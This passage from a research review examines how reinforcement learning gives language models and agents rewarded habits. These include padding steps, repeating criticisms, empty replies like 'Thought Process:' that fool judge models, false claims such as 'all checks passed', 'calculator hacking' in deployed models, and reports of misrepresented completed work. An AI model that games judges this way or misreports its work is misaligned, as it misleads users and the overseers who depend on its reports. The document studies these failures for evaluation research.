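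Rahman and colleagues fixed this with three format rules: one answer section, one final expression in a box and nothing after the answer. An answer that broke any rule received no reward. With these rules, training on the judge's verdicts raised average accuracy on six tests from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on checked answers. Random rewards had improved the same base model in other experiments, but a control run with coin-toss rewards did not improve here, so that effect does not explain the gain.

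**Extra steps.** The second reward in the table was

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. After 80 updates, the model solved one problem in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same correct answer. Some of the new steps only restated the notation or announced what the next step would do.

Suppose a failed attempt has 19 steps, three of them incorrect, so 84% are correct. Adding 20 trivial correct steps raises the share to 92%. This increases the reward by only about 0.03, but group-based training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the attempts at a problem fail and differ mainly in how much padding they contain, padding will determine most of the credit.

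Another design kept positive credit only for steps that the judge marked correct, and negative credit only for steps that it marked incorrect. Solutions still grew to more and more steps. The judge had trouble with long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect, so the rule no longer filtered out much credit. After Rahman and colleagues added a penalty for extra steps, this design was their most accurate, averaging 44.0% on three tests, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone.

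A third design divided the credit for each correct step by the number of steps. The model responded by putting its whole solution in a single step. Each formula gave a higher score to one way of dividing a solution than to another, whether or not the mathematics was right. The opposite results show that the models had no general preference for long or short solutions.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the model had almost finished an arithmetic sequence problem when it began repeating "Let's solve the first 9 terms", until the line broke down into single words. The two process reward models scored steps without linking them closely to the final answer, and their scores kept rising as the answers became longer and more repetitive.

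**Repeated criticisms.** Wang and colleagues first rewarded their models for covering as many of the human criticisms as possible, so the models listed a huge number of criticisms. The next version used the F1 score, which also counts the share of the model's criticisms that match a human one. The models eventually learned to repeat identical criticisms.

Repetition can raise an F1 score if the scorer counts each copy. Suppose a person makes two criticisms and the model makes three, only one of which matches. A third of the model's criticisms match and they cover half of the person's, so the F1 score is 0.4. If the model states the matching criticism ten times, 10 of its 12 criticisms match and the F1 score rises to 0.63. This crosses the 0.5 threshold that Wang and colleagues set for the extra reward, although the model has added nothing new. They fixed the problem by telling the scorer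 to check for repetition first.

Padding and repetition are probably rituals too, but the evidence is less complete. Both became common as the scores rose in the experiments, which did not test whether removing them from otherwise identical attempts would change accuracy. Some extra steps might help a model keep track of its work, even if the overall strategy makes it less accurate.

### Scores that cannot accumulate

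Zhang and colleagues designed a process reward model that gives no positive scores for individual steps. For each step t, it estimates h(t), the chance that the solution first goes wrong at that step, given that it was right until then. The chance that the solution is still right after T steps is

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

and the reward for each step is log(1 − h(t)), which is always zero or negative. If h is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 for three steps, S(3) is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. The rewards are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.05, and they add up to log 0.684. A harmless sentence that the model repeats 50 times has an h close to zero each time, so it adds almost nothing.

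Training with these rewards stayed stable without checked answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.8%, compared with 76.2% for checked answers alone and about 72% for the two standard process reward models. Combining these rewards with checked answers raised accuracy to 80.4%.

Zhang and colleagues derived their reward from the shaping theorem, using log S as the potential, but the theorem does not explain the stability. The theorem guarantees that shaping will not change which policies are best under the original reward, but the runs without checked answers had no original reward. The model's total reward was log S(T), which is a learned estimate of success and does not drop out at the end. If the estimate were too high for some kind of bad answer, the formula would reward that answer.

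Making every step score negative is not enough either. When Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of the two standard models' scores, the answers became very short. This could be because each added step lowers the total when scores are negative. But answers also became very short when the researchers rewarded 1 − h(t), which is positive, so the sign of the reward cannot fully explain the result. Their own version may work mainly because it estimates the chance of a correct result more accurately.

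It also led models to write phrases such as "wait", "let's check" and "however" more often as accuracy improved. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of useful self-reflection. That is plausible, but counting phrases cannot show whether the models were checking their work or just writing as if they were.

Another way to stop scores from accumulating is to reward each achievement only once. Chittepu and colleagues replaced the language model's scores with ten stage rewards, for example for loading the data, removing all missing values and writing a valid file of predictions. A program checks the actual data and the tool logs before giving a reward. It rewards each stage once per trace, and only if the agent has already completed the earlier stages. Repeating a stage or merely announcing that it is complete therefore adds nothing to the score. The search produced more valid and better-performing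 solutions with these rewards than with the language model's scores. However, someone has to know the stages in advance, and an agent with an unusual but sensible approach might receive little reward.

### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues train AgentPRM using two quantities they call promise (the chance of success) and progress (the change in that chance). AgentPRM outputs only its estimate of promise and does not reward progress separately. Progress affects only how it learns to make that estimate.

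If M(t) is the model's estimate after step t and Q(t) is the target that it should learn, the training error has two parts:

½ × [M(t) − Q(t)]² + β × [(M(t) − M(t−1)) − (Q(t) − Q(t−1))]²

The first part penalises errors in estimated promise, and the second part, weighted by β, penalises errors in estimated progress. Suppose the targets for two consecutive steps are 0.3 and 0.5. A model that predicts 0.4 and 0.6 is too high by 0.1 both times, but it gets the change right, so the second part is zero. A model that predicts 0.4 and 0.4 is also off by 0.1 each time, but it predicts no change, so the second part is 0.2² = 0.04, multiplied by β.

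The progress term should help in a search, where comparing actions matters more than knowing the exact chance of success. The 3-billion-parameter agent scored 76.0 on the shopping task with AgentPRM, but only 54.5 in an equally wide search with a model that learned promise alone. AgentPRM also estimates its targets differently from most earlier process reward models, so the progress term may not account for the whole gap.

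The extra term gives little protection against false progress already in the targets. If the targets rise after an agent writes "all checks passed", AgentPRM will learn to reproduce the rise. It estimates its targets partly from its own earlier predictions, so mistakes can persist for a while, although the target for the last step is always the real result.

Xi and colleagues also applied AgentPRM to reinforcement learning. This is a harder test than search because the policy changes in response to the scores and may start to produce text unlike the scoring model's training data.

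Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a criticism would match a human one, so that they could also reward criticisms for which they had no human example. This model gradually became less accurate as the policy changed if they kept it fixed, but it stayed accurate if they updated it at every step with new criticisms from the current policy, scored against human ones. The updated version also trained better policies.

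They also rewarded good criticism only when the model had chosen the right response, so a model could no longer make up for a wrong choice with criticism that scored well. Without this condition, the quality of the criticisms stopped improving and sometimes declined later in training. But the condition had little effect on the final models, whose average accuracy on seven tests was about 63.4% with it and 62.8% without it.

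## Judge models that reward the look of work

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a judge model accepted replies that contained no answer, even though it only had to compare each reply with a known correct answer. By the end of the run, the model being trained was responding to almost every question with only the words "Thought Process:".

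### The collapsed run

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a much larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The policy generated four replies to each of 30,000 questions. The judge received the question, the reply and the correct answer, and the reply earned a reward if the judge classified it as matching the correct answer.

During training, the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Zhao and colleagues then tested the trained policy on 5,000 new questions. It replied "Thought Process:" to 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." to another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of the replies correct.

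This is the clearest case of a learned ritual. Training made the phrase dominant, the judge rewarded it, and measuring real success requires no hidden tests because a reply without an answer cannot be right. The case still differs considerably from the rituals an agent might learn. Each attempt was a single reply, with no tools or intermediate steps, and the phrase replaced the work instead of accompanying it. Anyone who read a few replies would have noticed the problem, but a useless check in the middle of a competent 200-step trace is much harder to spot.

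Zhao and colleagues describe only one collapsed run, but Gupta and Joshi report a close parallel in their review. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on mathematics problems ten times, each time with a judge that answered yes or no. Five runs collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty replies.

### Ten replies without an answer

To test other judges, Zhao and colleagues chose ten replies that contain no answer. Four are a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six are openings such as "Thought process:" and "Solution", including the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". They paired each reply with 18,252 questions from five test sets covering general knowledge, school arithmetic and competition mathematics. Accepting any of these replies is an error, and the general-purpose judges had instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions.

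| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one reply on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM, a specialised 7B judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |

A judge model that accepts few empty replies on average can still accept them often on a particular test. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted only 0.7% of the empty replies on one general test set, but it accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems. A judge's performance on ordinary answers also doesn't reliably predict how often it will accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet accepted empty replies more than four times as often.

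Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer empty replies. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but it was nearly useless as a judge. Errors rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The two Llama models differed little.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a large judge may solve the question itself and compare its own solution, rather than the reply, with the correct answer. When they removed the question from the judge's instructions, Qwen2.5-72B's average error fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on one set of open-ended reasoning questions.

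The results for individual replies point to two separate errors. On school arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time and "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time, so the phrase added almost nothing. A judge that ignored the reply and could easily solve the problem would be expected to produce this result. On the much harder problems of the AIME, a mathematics competition, the model accepted a blank space only 17.9% of the time but "Solution" 90.9% of the time. Here it seems to have given credit for the appearance of a solution, since it could hardly have solved nine in ten of those problems while producing only a one-word verdict.

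### Training a judge to reject empty openings

For their repair, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 judged answers. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical example states that the problem requires finding a mode, a median and an average, but gives none of them. They labelled all these sentences as incorrect answers, added them to the original set, and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set.

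The new judge accepted the ten empty replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. None of the ten appeared in its training data. It agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM, which started from the same model and learned from the original 160,000 examples alone. Multi-sub RM had an average error of only 1.1%, so most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B came from ordinary training as a judge. The 20,000 negative examples removed most of the remaining error.

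The repair covers phrases that open a solution. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases at the end, such as those suggesting the model has checked its work, also need study. An agent's closing claim that it has verified a fix is more like these than like the opening phrases.

### How well judges assess whole traces

Judging an agent's trace is harder, because the judge must work out from a long record whether the agent succeeded. In one set of instructions, *AJ-Bench* (2026) asks the judge to consider whether the trace follows logical steps and achieves the goal, but a failed trace can still follow logical steps.

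For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 traces from web agents built on four models. Six experts labelled each trace as a success or a failure, and two experts agreed on 89.3% of a sample. The researchers then tested 12 judges. GPT-4o was the most precise, but 30% of the traces it passed were failures.

The table shows success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service.

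| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overrated every agent here, and Qwen2.5-VL by far the most. It therefore ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. A developer who used this judge to choose between the two would have picked the weaker agent.

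Some of the judges' errors came from accepting agents' false claims. In one task, an agent had to filter a list by an identification number. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the trace. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row instead of the second row, said that it had the right one, and the judge agreed. These examples do not show that training taught the agents to make false claims.

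The judges also had to identify whether an agent had repeated actions without making progress. GPT-4o mini found 59.1% of these cases when it saw neither a screenshot nor a text version of the final page, but only 18.5% when it saw the screenshot. A judge with more information about the result may therefore overlook more of the useless repetition that came before it.

A judge's success in a test can also be illusory. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, took correct runs from a simulated support desk and inserted a fault into one step of each. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was given only the request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was the same as for the correct runs, and it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi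 recommends subtracting the flag rate on the matching correct runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which here leaves zero.

### Which claims change the verdict

*Gaming the Judge* rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning in an experiment covering 800 web traces. In one trace, an agent looking for a hotel clicked on 31 March instead of 30 March, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the attempt as a failure. When the reasoning was rewritten to say that the system had confirmed the correct date, the judge changed its verdict to success, although the wrong click was still in the trace.

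The experiment compared five kinds of rewriting, and false claims of progress had the largest effect on average. Other kinds also raised the share of failed traces that passed:

- Confident, fluent wording usually added 5 to 10 percentage points.
- Blaming invented problems with the website added 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for o4-mini, which more than doubled o4-mini's error rate.
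- Careful-sounding deliberation, including explicit self-checks, had a relatively small effect.

For these judges, a show of checking therefore mattered less than a statement that something had worked. The bug-fixing agent would probably get less undeserved credit for writing "let me check this carefully" than for writing "all checks passed". The experiment did not vary length separately, so it cannot show whether longer reasoning helps by itself. Length is not essential, since Zhao and colleagues' policy earned its rewards with two words.

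This experiment and the test with ten empty replies show only that a cue can fool a judge, because nobody trained an agent against the judges in either. An agent might never produce the same misleading sentences.

### When training finds the cue

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistake only if it sometimes produces the cue that triggers it. Zhao and colleagues' run generated about 120,000 replies. A phrase with a fixed one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each reply would have an 11% chance of appearing at all. A phrase with a one-in-a-thousand chance would appear about 120 times, giving training many opportunities to reinforce it. Models often begin solutions with "Thought Process:", so the policy only had to learn to stop early.

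Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tested this directly by planting errors in a program that checked arithmetic answers. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", the policy's real accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When it wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a cue that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how often the policy initially used the cue and how much extra reward the cue brought.

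A judge's overall error rate poorly predicts the effect of training. A mistake that affects one answer in a thousand can come to dominate a policy's answers if the policy can trigger it reliably, while frequent random mistakes mostly slow learning. In another experiment from the review, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

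Developers already use judge models to train agents, as the K2 Team does for office work, but Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how errors in judging agents' work affect training. Zhao's run and the planted errors make it plausible that agents learn to make false claims of progress because judges reward them, but the studies of whole traces show only that judges do reward such claims.

### Training that misleads people

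People can make the same mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with rewards designed to imitate human judgement. In one task, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests. Then 35 people judged the answers, with up to three minutes for each answer, and ten students judged the programs, with up to ten minutes for each program.

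| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | Rose from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | Rose from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | Rose by 18.3 points |

Real correctness barely changed. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read. Other researchers often cite this result as an example of ordinary training producing persuasive errors.

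Later work weakens that reading. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. The reward models were not given the story. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Neither the policy nor the reward model had the information to identify the right answer, so the policy could learn little except how to sound convincing.

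They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it does not fully explain why the first model's reward rose as its accuracy fell.

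The original team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that shortened inputs are common in practice and that people with little time cannot check long documents either. This accurately describes some human supervision, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard training without mentioning these limits. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming result is less affected, though about 30% of the problem descriptions were also cut short. The experiment shows that training can make errors more convincing when the evaluator lacks the information to catch them, but it is weak evidence that this also happens when the evaluator has that information.

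People often struggle to grade long agent traces. *AgentLens* (2026) describes grading coding traces by hand as exhausting and error-prone. In its developers' small, informal comparisons, a judge model agreed with the human graders at least as well as they agreed with each other, though the judge and the graders could agree and still be wrong.

### Stronger judges and better evidence

Better judges may solve only some of these problems. The judges that Zhao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and some newer ones may reject every empty reply. Gupta and Joshi's review describes an experiment on medical answers in which a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the policy had not met. These errors rose from 39% to 65% of the newly credited criteria, while a strong judge showed no such trend. Even so, other judges that did not see the criteria preferred the untrained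 model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the criteria correctly, but the criteria left out part of what makes an answer good.

More deliberation helps some judges and harms others. When Zhao and colleagues asked judges to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average error on empty replies fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Adding different judges may help less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. By one estimate in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

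Warning a judge not to trust the agent's reasoning also helps only partly. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning cut the effect of false progress claims from 27 to 18 percentage points for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. The more resistant judges also rejected more real successes. Removing the agent's reasoning leaves nothing to rewrite but lowered o4-mini's recognition of real successes by about 13 points. The reasoning contains useful information about what the agent was doing as well as false claims.

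A better set of criteria might avoid this trade-off. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, used traces with known results to revise a judge's written criteria automatically. On customer-service tasks, the judge with revised criteria passed 11.5% of failed traces, compared with 17.3% for a generic judge. The difference is three traces, so it could easily be due to chance.

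Evidence from the environment is more promising, but only if the judge uses it. The judges in *Gaming the Judge* had screenshots that contradicted the false claims. When told to check each step, Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge caught every fault of the four kinds it had previously been unable to detect, and wrongly flagged none of the 100 correct runs. The runs came from a script, however, so no agent had learned to disguise its mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gives its judges the results of independent tests and tells them to distinguish checks an agent planned from checks it ran.

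A program can inspect the result without reading the agent's account of it. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two evaluators with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. A program that directly inspected the software's final state agreed with people on 113 tasks, and a judge model agreed on 95. The judge often had to infer the result from the part of a terminal visible on screen.

The rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues studied accepted only 55.9% of real successes because they rejected correct answers in unexpected forms. One check required the exact text "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer. A check that rejects correct answers is less likely to create rituals than a judge that accepts false claims, although an agent may still learn pointless formatting to pass the check.

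Developers can also retrain a judge on the cues that fool it. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge has not been used to train a policy, but Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu tried a similar repair during training. The repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two sets of problems. A new search still found cues that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Occasionally using a reliable check may not remove a habit either. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a correct checker had to replace the faulty one at every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the policy kept producing the cue.

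## Habits found in deployed models and agent traces

Most of the habits described so far appeared in models that researchers trained for an experiment. OpenAI has found two in models that people used through ChatGPT. One model did calculations with its web browser while behaving as if it had searched the web, and several models kept mentioning goblins. Traces of coding and web agents contain many other recurring patterns, including loops, repeated tests and false reports of success. Researchers have mostly counted these patterns without removing them, so it is usually unclear whether they are rituals.

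### Calculator hacking

In some conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser tool to do a calculation, then carried on as if it had done a search. OpenAI's researchers described this in December 2025 and called it calculator hacking. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, write that the model "learned to invoke search superficially". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies the habit as reward hacking. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment the company identified in the ChatGPT conversations it analysed, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026.

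OpenAI could have found the habit before releasing GPT-5.1 by using a method called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. They take real conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
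4. Another model grades the replies for each known kind, which gives a forecast of how common it will be.
5. After the release, the same graders check real replies to see whether the forecast was right.

When grading for misalignment, which includes calculator hacking, the graders see the new model's reasoning as well as its reply. Williams and colleagues used the method to audit GPT-5.1 after its release, and they identified calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but it is a single example of a fairly common habit.

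Williams and colleagues finalised their forecast for the later GPT-5.4 after the model's release but before they looked at the results. They expected 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but found 35.2, or about one reply in 2,800. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked.

Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulation and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that the simulation ran the model through different software from the version that served users. A habit that involves a tool may be especially hard to reproduce if the tool works differently in the simulation. The observed rate is a share of all replies, including those that didn't need a browser, so calculator hacking may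 be much more common among replies that use one.

Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed the habit about as often as it had in real use, although the conversations came from much older models. The habit therefore appears even when earlier replies don't contain it, and outside researchers could have found it without OpenAI's private data.

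### Whether calculator hacking is a ritual

The habit appeared with GPT-5.1, so that model's training probably produced it. Classifying it as reward hacking also implies that it raised the reward. An evaluator could have rewarded calculations as much as searches if it gave credit for using the browser without checking what the model did with it. Calculating may also have spared the model from having to cite search results, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the habit as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The published rates measure how often the habit occurs, but not how much reward it earned.

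Its effect on correctness is also unknown, and could be positive or negative. A calculation may prevent a mistake when a user asks for the monthly payments on a loan, but it is no substitute for looking up today's interest rate. If the model could easily do the calculation without a tool, using one probably changes nothing.

Researchers could measure the effect by replaying conversations from just before the browser call. The model would do its calculation in one set of replays, have the call blocked in a second, and have to do a real search in a third. If the calculation raised the reward without changing the accuracy of the answers, the habit would be a ritual. The third set would show how much accuracy the model loses by not searching.

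The habit may also mislead users, who are likely to trust an answer more if they think it comes from a search. Showing people the same answer with and without the apparent search would test this.

### Goblins

OpenAI knows more about the reward that led its models to mention goblins. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so the company checked its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Both words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

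OpenAI traced the second increase to Nerdy, an optional personality with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without that personality.

The playful instructions explain part of this difference. The rest probably came from a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the personality. This reward favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. That is strong evidence that outputs with goblins scored higher, but those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could isolate the effect of the word by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in the same output and scoring it again.

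The habit then spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. If some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, a model trained on them mentions goblins more often, and its outputs may then enter the next set of examples. OpenAI found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

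OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4's responses fell. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress these mentions.

The goblins are a rewarded habit but only a borderline ritual. With the Nerdy instructions, answers that mentioned goblins tended to score higher, and the goblins probably didn't make those answers more accurate. But users of that personality had chosen a playful style, so they may have wanted an occasional goblin. Without the instructions, the reward did not apply, and the goblins were closer to an inert habit. A goblin also doesn't make a task look closer to completion, and because the reward measured style, a higher score could not be a false estimate of success.

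### Longer attempts and loops

Failed attempts at coding tasks are longer than successful ones, as one might expect if agents repeat themselves more when they fail. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three agents on two sets of software issues, SWE-Bench Lite and SWE-Bench Verified.

| Agent | Extra length of failed attempts, Lite | Extra length of failed attempts, Verified |
|---|---|---|
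| SWE-agent | 12.6% | 18.5% |
| OpenHands | 31.0% | 82.5% |
| Prometheus | 56.6% | 50.7% |

The extra length of failed attempts is weak evidence of useless repetition on its own, because an agent that solves the problem can stop early. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of finding the fix at each step, stops when it does, and gives up after 40 steps. Its successful attempts take 14 steps on average and its failed attempts all take 40, even though every step was equally likely to help.

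According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Bouzenia and Pradel studied traces from three coding agents and found that in failed attempts, the agents repeated cycles of actions without adapting to the results. They also found that an action contradicted the reasoning before it in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, but these mismatches were strongly associated with failure. Since they examined finished traces, they could not measure whether breaking a cycle would have prevented the failure. A task that is too hard for the agent could cause both the repetition and the failure.

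Successful attempts also contain wasted work. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) describes software that labels each action and its effect, then looks for recurring patterns that may signal trouble. Attempts that solved the issue still differed in how much work failed along the way and when they made progress. The paper does not test whether changing an agent's prompts, memory or checks would improve its behaviour, leaving that to future experiments.

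*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) covers many more traces (143,209). It reports that agents with nearly equal success can work in reproducibly different ways. Their overall behaviour patterns remained recognisable across programming languages and software projects. A pattern that persists across an agent's tasks is a good candidate for a learned habit. However, the patterns changed with the model, the harness and the amount of effort requested, so training is only one possible source.

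Equal success also doesn't show that the differences between agents are useless. One agent may need to read many files before an edit, while another can skip this because it makes fewer mistakes. The first agent could do worse if it stopped reading those files.

### Repeated checks and plans

Chen and colleagues provide better evidence on self-written tests because they changed how often agents wrote them. The agents ran these tests more often on issues they failed to solve, partly because they also wrote more test files for those issues. They ran each file an average of 1.69 times for unsolved issues and 1.44 times for solved ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents therefore did not typically rerun the same test many times, although the averages don't rule out a few such cases.

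About four in five test runs finished without an error. One of these runs is pointless only if nothing has changed since the previous run.

Chen and colleagues used prompts to encourage or discourage new test files, but this made no significant difference to the number of issues solved. For three of the four models, it did substantially change the number of calls to the model or the amount of text it processed. Much of the testing may therefore have affected the amount of computation more than whether the issues were solved. The experiment did not use a judge model, so it cannot show whether the tests would also have raised a judge's score.

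The timing of checks may help to separate exploration from habit. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026), five models played a game in which they collected keys and left through a door. They could see only nearby squares and had to use energy to look further or reveal hidden squares. They did most of this exploring in the first few steps, when the information could affect the most later decisions. Useful exploration should follow this pattern, whereas a habit might continue at the same rate after nothing was left to learn.

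Some models checked more and played more efficiently, but this strategy may also have led them to complete fewer games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied the game's conditions, not the amount of checking, so other differences between the models could be the cause.

Plans and status files raise the same problem. An agent that rewrites its plan every ten steps may be adding what it has learned or just producing a document that looks organised. Counting the rewrites cannot distinguish the two. An experimenter could let the agent write each new plan but give it back the old one, then compare its success rate with that of an agent that can read its updates. If the rates were the same, reading the updates would not be helping, though writing them might still help the agent think.

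### False reports of completion

Agents sometimes report success after failing, possibly because they have not noticed the failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 attempts at 89 terminal tasks, using seven models in three harnesses, and 1,184 of the attempts failed. A language model drafted labels for the traces, and two people reviewed each failed attempt.

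Many attempts went wrong long before they showed any sign of trouble. Half of the failed attempts contained the decisive mistake by step 7, half were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible evidence of failure by about step 16. An agent can therefore work competently for several steps after it has lost any chance of completing the task. If it reports good progress during those steps, the report is false, but the agent may have no evidence of that.

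People added the label "point of no return" afterwards. It means only that the agent did not recover, and new continuations from that step might sometimes succeed.

The tests for these tasks checked only the final state of the computer, so a false report could not improve the result. If training did encourage such reports, the reward must have come from elsewhere, such as a judge model that rated them as true. Zhao, Li and colleagues compared finished models and harnesses, so their data cannot link an agent's behaviour to a particular reward.

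OpenAI also tracks false reports in ordinary use of ChatGPT. The table shows some of Williams and colleagues' other results.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

About one GPT-5.4 reply in 390 misrepresented what the model had done. This rate covers all kinds of ChatGPT replies, including those with no task to complete, so it may be much higher among replies that report on a task.

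Strict formatting instructions can also lead to false reports. In one test in the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI asked models questions about images that it had removed. When the prompt strictly limited the form of the answer, for example to a single whole number, GPT-5.2 answered anyway 88.8% of the time. With looser requirements, this fell to 54%. GPT-5.1 answered about 34% of the time in both cases. GPT-5.2 seems to have followed the format so strictly that it often did not say the image was missing. A general habit of claiming success would not explain why the format made so much difference.

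We know more about how false reports affect judges than how they affect the agents' work. Experiments that rewrote the claims in finished traces changed the judges' verdicts, but they couldn't show how the claims affected the work, which was already done. During an attempt, a false report may do harm by ending it too early. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes "all checks passed" after a faulty repair and submits the change. If the software blocked that sentence and made the agent run the tests, the agent might find the fault and try again. In that case, the false report would be lowering the agent's success rate.

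### Choosing a worse action despite encoding a better one

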